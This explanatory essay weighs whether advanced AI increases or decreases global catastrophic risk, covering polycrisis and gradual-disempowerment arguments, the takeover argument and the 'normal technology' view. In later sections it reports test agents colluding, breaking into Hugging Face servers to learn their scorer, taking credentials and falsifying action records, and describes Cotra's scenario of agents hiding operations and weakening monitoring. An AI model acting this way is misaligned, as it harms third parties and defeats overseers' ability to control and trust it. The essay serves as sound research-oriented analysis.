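| After 10 years, at 5% risk; ends all other dangers | 7% |
| After 10 years, at 2% risk; ends all other dangers | 4% |

With these numbers, the transition lowers the total risk only if it removes more than about a quarter of the yearly danger from other sources. But it might also create a lasting danger of its own. The EA Forum entry treats natural dangers as typically state risks and some human-made ones as step risks, although nuclear weapons, which are human-made, have remained a danger since their invention. If AI removed all the older dangers but its misuse then carried a 0.15% risk each year, the total risk would return to about 18%.

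The case for making the transition at once also assumes that waiting would do little to make it safer. Each year of delay adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk from other dangers, so delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of the transition by more than that. A ten-year wait that cut the transition risk from 5% to 2% would lower the total risk from 5% to about 4%, while a wait that achieved nothing would raise it to about 7%. A pause that only the careful developers observed might make the transition more dangerous.

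The starting figure of 0.2% a year matters just as much. At 0.02% a year, the risk over a century would be only 2%, so a transition to advanced AI that carried a 5% risk would make the world less safe even if it ended every other danger. Bostrom held a similar view in 2014. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book, he thought the dangers of remaining without advanced AI were low compared with the one-time risk of creating it, and so considered rapid progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable. One reader objected, citing the "Great Filter", the idea that something stops nearly all life from becoming a civilisation visible across space. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity and is something other than AI, waiting may be more dangerous than Bostrom thought.

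*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the EA Forum, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, which surprised its author. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across the full range of mental tasks. The author also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. Economists' growth models of existential risk address a related trade-off.

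Bostrom (2026) has since made a case for speed on different grounds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He considers only the interests of people now alive, nearly all of whom will otherwise die within a century. In the online version, he notes that he set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk, so the paper does not address whether haste would make humanity as a whole safer. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper's position accelerationism and found it abhorrent in present circumstances.

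### Knowledge and political will

Critics of the optimistic case doubt that the older dangers persist because people don't know how to address them. Engineers already know how to generate electricity without burning coal, and the nuclear powers know how to dismantle warheads. If the obstacle is political will, faster research may change little. Amodei partly agrees, and says that regulation or misplaced fear greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight, even though both technologies worked.

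He replies that political will depends partly on cost. He expects AI-assisted research to make cutting emissions so much cheaper and less disruptive that many objections weaken. Whether AI has so far saved more emissions than it has caused is a separate question. Technology can also reduce the number of people who have to cooperate. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment each time they catch it. A one-dose vaccine would simplify the task, and releasing altered mosquitoes that spread through the wild population might take only a few central decisions.

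The history of smallpox supports both sides. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the disease survived until an organised worldwide campaign eradicated it in the 1970s, so knowledge alone was not enough. But the campaign also relied on freeze-dried vaccine that kept in hot climates and a forked needle that needed little training to use, and these inventions made eradication affordable.

The reply is weakest for war. Amodei expects AI to improve health, but he sees no strong reason to think it will also favour peace, because it can help both sides in a conflict. His preferred strategy is for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support the coalition. Rivals might respond by speeding up their own AI development, which would make a careful transition less likely.

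Hassabis hopes that abundance will remove some of the causes of conflict. He argues that if AI helped to perfect fusion, batteries and superconductors, energy would cost almost nothing, and countries short of water could desalinate as much seawater as they needed. Perrigo objected that land would still be finite and that people could still amass wealth. Hassabis conceded that people would probably still want power, and that politics would have to deal with it. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it pledged that the laboratory's AI would never be used for military purposes. Google has since dropped that pledge, and Hassabis defended the change partly by saying that the world had become much more dangerous.

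Suppose that half of the yearly danger in the worked example came from war and that AI eliminated only the other half. The total risk would then be 14%, still below 18%, but about two-thirds of the original reduction would be lost.

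## The case that AI makes existing crises worse together

The calculation of state and step risk treats advanced AI as a one-time risk with a single probability. Some researchers think AI could also cause a catastrophe gradually, through familiar harms such as hackers locking a hospital out of its records, a forged video spreading before an election, or a firm replacing its call centre with software. None of these events threatens humanity on its own, but these researchers worry that AI will make them more frequent and that together they will weaken the institutions that normally contain them.

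The philosopher Adam Bales turned this worry into an explicit argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). The argument has three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms; these harms will interact, doing much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone; and the combined damage will cause an existential catastrophe or amount to one. Bales argues only that each claim is plausible enough to deserve further study. He compares this approach to that of NASA engineers, who prepare for a space mission by studying failures that are plausible enough to guard against, without first proving that any will occur.

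### Assumptions and harms

Bales assumes that the coming decades will resemble the present in three respects. Many people, companies and governments will share power, so nobody can safely ignore the united opposition of everyone else. Change will speed up, but people will still be able to follow it, at least with AI tools. AI agents will become common but won't pursue any goal to extremes, unlike the machine that conquers the world to make paperclips in a well-known thought experiment. He also assumes that AI will become much more capable and spread through the economy, the armed forces and research. Someone who doubts that machines will suddenly take over can accept all of these assumptions. They describe only the starting point, which Bales thinks later events could overturn.

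Four of the harms he lists come from deliberate misuse: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and dangerous weapons. The others are accidents, unemployment and lower wages, and the concentration of wealth and power. He cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. AI could increase accidental harm even if it made fewer mistakes than people, because one fault in a widely used system could bring down everything that depends on it. The effect on jobs is less certain because new kinds of work may replace those that software takes over, although workers would need time to learn them.

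This first claim is the easiest to accept, and the case for it has grown stronger since Bales finished the paper in February 2025. He called the hacking abilities of language models rudimentary, which is no longer true of frontier models.

### Four ways to weaken the response

The argument depends mostly on the claim that one harm can make another worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-assisted cyberattacks alone would do 10 units of damage and AI-written disinformation alone another 10. If the disinformation led people to distrust official warnings and ignore advice to update their software, the attacks might do 15 units of damage, making the total 25 instead of 20.

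Bales focuses on harms that reduce society's general capacity to respond, rather than on individual pairs like these, because such harms would make every other harm worse. He describes four ways AI could reduce this capacity.

AI could break the *social contract* by raising unemployment and inequality. Bales draws on historical work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In their account, growing inequality makes more people seek elite positions, both to escape relative poverty and to share in the elite's power. Many fail, and some of them try to overthrow the system with support from a wider public alienated by inequality. The conflict weakens the state and can lead to attempted coups. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls such political instability a second-order effect because it results from unemployment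 caused by AI, and thinks researchers often neglect such effects.

Frequent AI-enabled attacks could exhaust society's capacity to respond to other crises. Covid-19, for example, absorbed so much of Britain's governmental, medical and scientific effort that at its peaks the health system had little to spare for anything else. A run of disasters can also leave people too worn out to deal with the next one, which researchers call disaster fatigue.

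*Elites might not act* because the harm doesn't reach them. The closure of a public hospital matters less to people who can pay for a private one, and street violence matters less to people who live in gated communities. If the most powerful people notice the damage least, governments may respond late or not at all.

Finally, disinformation could *degrade public knowledge* by leading some people to believe false reports and others to stop believing true ones. Since AI would also be changing society quickly, even careful citizens might struggle to stay informed, and the public might never agree on what the problem was.

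Some of these effects could reinforce each other. Disinformation might disrupt the economy and raise unemployment, and people who lost their jobs might become more receptive to disinformation. If each round does a fixed fraction *r* of the damage of the previous round, and *r* is below 1, the total damage is the first round's damage divided by (1 − *r*). That is twice the first round's damage when *r* is 0.5 and ten times when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

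The research on inequality and the experience of Covid-19 make these mechanisms credible, but neither is about AI. Bales does not measure how far AI has weakened any society's response.

### Three routes to catastrophe

The first route is *extreme concentration of power*. A few people, companies or states might receive most of AI's benefits and use them to gain more power. Autocrats could control their populations with autonomous weapons and surveillance, while disinformation kept their opponents from organising. Bales counts this as an existential catastrophe if it lasts, because permanent domination by dictators, monopolies or a few superpowers would probably rule out a much better future.

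In a *systemic loss of control*, nobody is in charge. Businesses and governments hand decisions to AI because it is better, faster or cheaper, and those that refuse lose ground to competitors. Eventually AI makes most of the decisions that shape society. Many of the systems would serve the narrow interests of their owners, and competition between them could lead to war. Many would also pursue easily measured targets, such as national income, rather than the well-being they are supposed to represent. For example, a highly polluting industrial policy might raise national income but leave people no better off. Governments already make this mistake, but Bales expects AI to make it on a larger scale and with less human influence. Reversing course would be hard because people would have lost the necessary skills, and any group that gave up AI on its own would fall behind.

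The last route is an *AI takeover*. People who argue directly that AI could take over usually assume it would be both extremely capable and strongly inclined to seek power. Bales argues that AI would need less of both to take over a weakened society. If AI already ran most institutions, it would have little left to seize, and a divided public might not recognise the danger in time. Concentrated power is also easier to capture. He mentions a theory that the Spanish conquered much of South America more easily than North America because power in the south was more centralised.

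A permanent dictatorship or a lasting loss of control could be an existential catastrophe without mass deaths. The possibility most relevant to global catastrophe in the usual sense, which Bales mentions only in a footnote, is that a society less able to respond would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war, whatever caused it. AI would then raise the chance that a disaster spreads worldwide, even if AI didn't cause the disaster.

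Even if each claim is plausible, the chance that all three are true may be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first has a 90% chance of being true, the second a 50% chance if the first is true, and the third a 5% chance if both are. The chance of catastrophe by this path would then be about 2%. An outcome that unlikely can still be a serious risk, given what humanity would lose.

### Sudden collapse and slow decline

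*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which predates Bales's work, distinguishes two paths to an AI catastrophe. On the *decisive* path, one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing the world's resources, ends or cripples civilisation. On the *accumulative* path, many smaller AI harms erode society's resilience until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. Polycrisis researchers would call the smaller harms stresses and the final event the trigger.

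Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy, and forged media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets, and riots follow. Governments are too overwhelmed at home to coordinate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

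In Kasirzadeh's account, a society could absorb AI harms for years with little visible change until it reaches a threshold where a modest further disturbance makes it fail. The 2040 story illustrates this poorly, because simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To catch these accumulating harms, she would have many regulators watch their own sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for systemic risk. By contrast, to prevent a decisive catastrophe, she recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to controls on nuclear weapons.

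She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread worldwide, but the world economy recovered, so it's weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a path that does not require a collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to educate its citizens, and one that relies on human soldiers cannot treat the population they come from too badly.

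AI could remove that dependence. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments in such an economy with those of oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. AI could also write, recommend and even consume much of the culture that shapes people's beliefs, so ideas that harmed people could spread more easily.

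A remedy in one area can shift the problem to another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy food again, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, and a harsher one, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until some cannot afford necessities.

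Bales and Kasirzadeh worry about societies that can no longer cope. Kulveit and colleagues add that a society could do very well by ordinary measures, with a growing economy and falling crime, while its people lose the power to direct it. Anyone watching only for crises would miss this change. The argument requires AI to replace almost all human work. If people were still needed for much valuable work, companies and governments would have to take their wishes into account.

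### Farms, forests and the 14 traps

These scenarios mostly concern more capable AI than exists today. A 2021 paper by Victor Galaz and colleagues looks at narrow AI tools already used in farming, fish farming and forestry. Co-author Seth Baum summarises it in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability*. Sensors gather environmental data, and programs trained on it help people decide how to manage a farm or forest. The benefits, such as higher crop yields, can be substantial.

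Galaz and colleagues used Crunchbase, a database of business investments, to count $8.5 billion of investment in these tools worldwide between 2007 and 2020, most of it in agriculture. The United States had by far the most companies, but China had almost 3.5 times as much investment. The figures predate general-purpose chatbots and are now mainly of historical interest. They also measure money invested, which is a poor measure of how much of the world's food supply relied on the tools.

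The team identified three dangers. AI programs may give bad advice where sensors are scarce, and they struggle to learn from the knowledge local farmers have built up over generations. A few companies may end up doing much of the world's environmental analysis, so a small fault could spread widely. Farms with more connected equipment are also more exposed to hackers, a risk the FBI and the US Department of Agriculture had already raised. Baum's summary gives no case of faulty AI advice causing widespread crop failure.

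A tool can also work as intended and make the wider system more fragile. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, discusses drones that reduce pesticide use on the fields where they fly. But few smallholders can get them, so larger farms gain an advantage and expand. Large farms tend to grow a single crop, which requires heavy pesticide use. Pérez-Ortiz proposes, as a general claim for others to test, that AI systems whose designers ignore such wider effects are more likely to increase instability than to reduce it. Testing this would require an agreed measure of instability and comparable regions with and without the technology.

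The preprint *Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis* examines AI's role in the 14 "Anthropocene traps" that Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues identified. It finds that AI may help people gather information, use resources efficiently and study ecosystems, but that it also encourages growth for its own sake, ties societies to infrastructure that is hard to replace, intensifies arms races and distances people from the natural world. The preprint attributes these mixed effects to how deeply AI is embedded in the institutions and economies that drive the polycrisis, and it calls for political reform.

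The abstract lists these effects without weighing them, and a framework made up only of harmful practices may tilt the findings towards harm.

### AI's benefits and stronger states

Bales deliberately leaves out AI's benefits because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong, and he expects the harms to outweigh the benefits in such a future. He mentions that AI might defend computer systems better than it attacks them and, in a footnote, that a dramatic accident might prompt regulation that prevents other harms. Setting these possibilities aside is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but we cannot tell from it whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

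AI can make the world safer overall even if its harms interact as Bales describes. In the invented example, the attacks did 15 units of damage and the disinformation 10. Suppose AI also helps emergency services halve the damage from the attacks and from older dangers such as storms, while disinformation still increases the damage from both by half. The attacks now do 7.5 units of damage, so the two AI harms total 17.5. Without the interaction they would total 15, so it still adds damage. But damage from the older dangers falls by a quarter, so AI lowers the overall total if those dangers were doing more than 70 units of damage before it arrived, and raises it if they were doing less. If disinformation instead doubled the damage from the attacks and the older dangers, it would cancel the improvement in emergency services, and AI would raise the total however large the older dangers were.

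Bales acknowledges that AI might increase state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. A more capable government could handle more emergencies at once and ease the strain on the social contract by paying for retraining and income support. But greater capacity would not give insulated elites a reason to act, and people might still distrust what the government told them.

His argument also contains a tension, because the interaction claim relies mostly on societies becoming less capable, while an autocrat needs a very capable state to hold on to extreme power. Bales suggests that capacity might fall in some countries and rise in others, or fall first and rise again after an authoritarian coup. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state could instead become both more capable and less answerable to its citizens. AI could replace officials and soldiers who might refuse orders,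 and help police stop protests before they begin. Such a government might contain an epidemic very quickly, but its citizens could not make it act if it chose not to. The evidence for this is mostly an analogy with oil states, but those still need people to run them.

### Whether weakened societies recover

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe only feedbacks that make matters worse. People who lose out from a new technology usually resist it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 the American screenwriters' union demanded protection from AI. AI now threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union's tradition of social protection might soften job losses,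 while China's government could restrict how companies use AI. A worldwide decline would require many different societies to fail in similar ways.

He also argues that people may react before very powerful AI exists. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of such AI changes society enough to redirect its development. Predicting a disaster could then help to prevent it.

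The charge that these accounts are one-sided is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh draws her accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries within a general decline. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, but think security forces equipped with AI could make it ineffective. They also expect any country that holds back to lose out to its competitors. The disagreement is mainly over how strong the corrections will be, and small differences in their strength matter a great deal. In the loop described earlier, lowering *r* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total damage.

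Resistance may itself become a crisis. Jedlička notes that the printing press helped spread Reformation ideas and plausibly contributed to the religious wars that followed. He thinks conflict over AI could also turn violent, and that a failed uprising might strengthen those in power for decades. If he is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but the future isn't much safer, because Bales expects social conflict to weaken the response to other harms.

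Societies have often recovered from damage from new technologies, but this is limited reassurance. Jedlička warns of survivorship bias, because the people who look back on those recoveries live in the societies that survived. Recovery can also be partial, as when health systems returned to normal after Covid-19 with exhausted staff. Kasirzadeh concedes that researchers have yet to build models of these feedbacks and test them against historical data. They also don't know which early signs would show that a society was close to losing its ability to correct itself.

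## Whether advanced AI is a new catastrophic hazard or an ordinary technology

Most of the gradual paths to catastrophe involve AI that does roughly what its owners want while society weakens. According to an older argument, the AI itself is the hazard, like a pathogen or an asteroid. If that is right, any assessment of AI's effect on catastrophic risk has to include a large new danger. If AI is instead an ordinary technology, however powerful, the dangers come mainly from how people build and use it, and familiar protections should work against them.

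### The takeover argument

The argument has four premises: AI systems will become more capable than people in most domains, developers cannot reliably set or check the goals of such systems, competition will push companies and governments to deploy the systems anyway, and the resulting failure could be permanent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define AGI strictly, as an agent that pursues complex goals over long periods and matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Many such agents working together might speed up research, industry and weapons development so much that whoever controlled them gained a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. If nobody controlled the agents, they would have that advantage themselves. Frontier models are still too unreliable to count as AGI by this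 definition. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that, besides ability, a system acting on its own would need the freedom to act, access to outside systems, a way to keep running, and safeguards too weak to stop it.

The second premise rests on how developers train these models. They reward a model for good results rather than writing goals into its code, so it may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied those results. A cleaning robot scored on how little dirt its camera detects could get a perfect score by covering the camera. Researchers call this specification gaming, and it requires no hostility. A capable system with the wrong goal might also seek money, computing power or freedom from interference, because these help with almost any goal. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power or resist being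 switched off.

Checking a model's goals is difficult because a model with a harmful goal might behave well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in five has a harmful goal, harmless models always pass a safety test, and harmful ones fail unless they recognise it. If harmful models recognise the test 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is harmful from 20% to about 5%. If they recognise it 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 18%.

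Sienicki and Sienicki express the general worry as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. But neither has an agreed unit, so nobody can yet calculate the gap. Knowing that it is widening also wouldn't be enough to tell whether it is dangerous, because that depends on its size too.

A developer who doubts a model's safety could wait, but competition may discourage this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the reasoning of people who want their country to race to AGI as a game between two countries, A and B. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

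| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because it undercounts the danger that racing creates, even for the winner. If the numbers are treated as real quantities, and the added risk when one or both countries race lowers each country's payoff by 1.5 points, racing alone is worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If one country races, the other gets 0.5 by racing too and −1.5 by holding back. Each country would then hold back if it trusted the other to do so, and race if it did not.

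Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion. Racing might make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but they doubt that any rival is, and they think cooperation and careful deterrence can influence whether a rival races. They add that a country that expects a rival to dominate it with AGI has a reason to attack before the rival finishes building it. A race could therefore end in catastrophe even if no AI escaped control.

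The last premise concerns recovery. Engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, but Grey and Segerie (2025) conclude in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a failure that permanently ends human control must be prevented, because learning from it would be impossible by definition.

This premise needs more support than it usually gets. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live in many places and circumstances. Anyone who argues that AI would cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and evidence that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't explain that. But a global catastrophe requires neither extinction nor a permanent loss of control, since people might regain control after an enormous loss of life.

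### How likely its holders think a takeover is

People who accept much of this argument disagree widely about how likely catastrophe is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, are at one extreme. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with methods like today's. They think training produces goals that nobody chose, and that humanity will not get a second attempt.

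Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within about thirty years. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. He is trying to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Much of the disagreement is about the second premise. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect researchers to learn how to set an AI's goals in time, while Bengio thinks a safer design may be possible.

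Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, published that February. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a lasting loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. They also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which supports the worry about checking AI systems. Some experts consider a loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so great.

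### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They use "normal" to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. They present a future in which AI remains normal as the median outcome, but don't attach probabilities to it.

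Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is about diffusion, the process by which people adopt a technology and reorganise their work around it. Researchers develop a new capability, companies turn it into products, users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage limits how fast the technology can spread. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

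They also think people mistake access for use. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% in 2024. These figures are too old to show how fast people are adopting AI in late 2026, but they show that headline adoption figures can be misleading.

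Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI system can do in principle (its capability) from how much it can change in the world (its power), which also depends on what people let it access and on laws, money and physical equipment. An AI that improved its own design would still face these limits, so they don't expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, an idea they consider either incoherent or impossible depending on the definition. They also doubt that AI can outclass people in most real tasks as it does in chess. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions, unlike most claims about superintelligence.

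Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that people can control an AI without knowing that its goals are right. Similarly, a bank doesn't need to know its cashiers' intentions if it limits what each can withdraw, records every transaction and requires a second signature for large sums. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that controlling AI this way didn't seem "particularly hard" and required no scientific breakthrough.

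### Resilience as policy

If dangers mostly arise in use, governments can reduce them by strengthening whatever AI might damage. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they contrast it with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation has been partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck. Its basic techniques are public, and in May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that freely downloadable models were only months behind the best closed ones. If a government relied on restriction alone, one discovery that made training much cheaper could leave society unprepared.

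They also worry about the loss of liberty. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The US government once tried to restrict strong encryption because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

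Thompson (2026) found Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs and growth persuasive but was more worried about danger, and they concede part of the point. Slow diffusion offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital or a ministry to change how it works. For misuse, their case depends on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do. They also admit that the US government has a poor record on resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Even if resilience is the best policy, the danger could still be high if governments fail to carry it out.

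The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to improve very quickly, challenges the view more broadly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the view's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control without alignment is enough, and that governments can give "speculative" risks a lower priority. Scott Alexander, who wrote a response for the group, sees self-improving AI as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is not central for them, but acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to achieving this. Their list of selected essays includes one from August 2026 that argues, based on early evidence from two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended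 AI research.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Until 2026, both sides argued largely from laboratory examples and the history of other technologies. Between 11 and 13 July that year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this, but OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. An unreleased research model caused most of the damage.

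Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task.

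According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied four private collections of code. They also broke into one other outside service. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that other developers rely on. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further.

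OpenAI was slow to notice the intrusion. Hugging Face detected it, partly with AI tools, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI spotted suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. It had received earlier warnings. Agents had been communicating in unintended ways since May, and on 27 June staff investigated an alert and decided that the test could continue. In early July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and fixed the problems it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the intrusion began.

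The outside investigation was narrow. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on 7 to 13 July, and did not examine why the safeguards failed or check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it supplied the data and could remove non-public information from what they published. They say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the Institute for Law & AI, discusses two further incidents that became public later. One, in May, involved RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute cites both as examples of the risk that companies will not report such events, so the public record may be incomplete.

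### What each side can infer

The intrusion supports the second premise of the takeover argument. Agents pursued a goal OpenAI had not intended, on a scale it had not foreseen, for days before anyone at the company understood what was happening. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions. The investigators found small-scale examples in about 7% of the transcripts they assessed. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not the people running the test, but people would have relied on the same records. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told WNYC that the intrusion showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations (*OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*).

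Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, goes much further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, but now feels that the incident is more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents may be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer models, and the company might hand them more and more of its work until governments and armies also depended on them.

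Cotra gives this as her personal view, and the evidence supports its beginning much better than its end. There is no scale on which an intrusion can be halfway to a takeover. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and nothing published shows that they had a lasting goal of gaining power. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to disaster into steps: a dangerous process has real effects, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, and civilisation cannot recover. In July, the first step occurred and the effects began to spread. Hugging Face then fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

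Someone who regards AI as normal technology can point to that recovery. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, compared the intrusion to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. The US government responded by funding a computer emergency response team, and the internet survived. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the July activity as unsafe. The security company Recorded Future went further, titling its analysis *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. A reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet.

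But the incident also counts against two of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. They wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, yet the model mainly responsible was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. They also thought control without alignment would be fairly easy, yet a leading AI company failed at it after several warnings. They could reply that giving agents tools on a connected network is a form of deployment, and that a careless failure doesn't show the task is hard. As of early September 2026, their list of selected essays had no title about the intrusion.

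OpenAI concluded, according to CyberScoop, that alignment had failed as much as security. The two explanations are compatible, because a badly aligned agent does harm only where control is weak, but they lead to different predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor's view gains support if companies apply known controls strictly and such incidents become rare even as models improve, while the takeover argument gains support if more capable agents keep getting past stricter controls.

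Neither result would establish how likely a global catastrophe is. The intrusion killed nobody and was far smaller than many attacks by human hackers. But it makes the hazard of AI acting against its developers' wishes harder to dismiss as purely theoretical.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object to the takeover argument's effect on public debate, whether or not the argument is correct. They fear that warnings about extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, disinformation and lost jobs.

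Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about various dangers.

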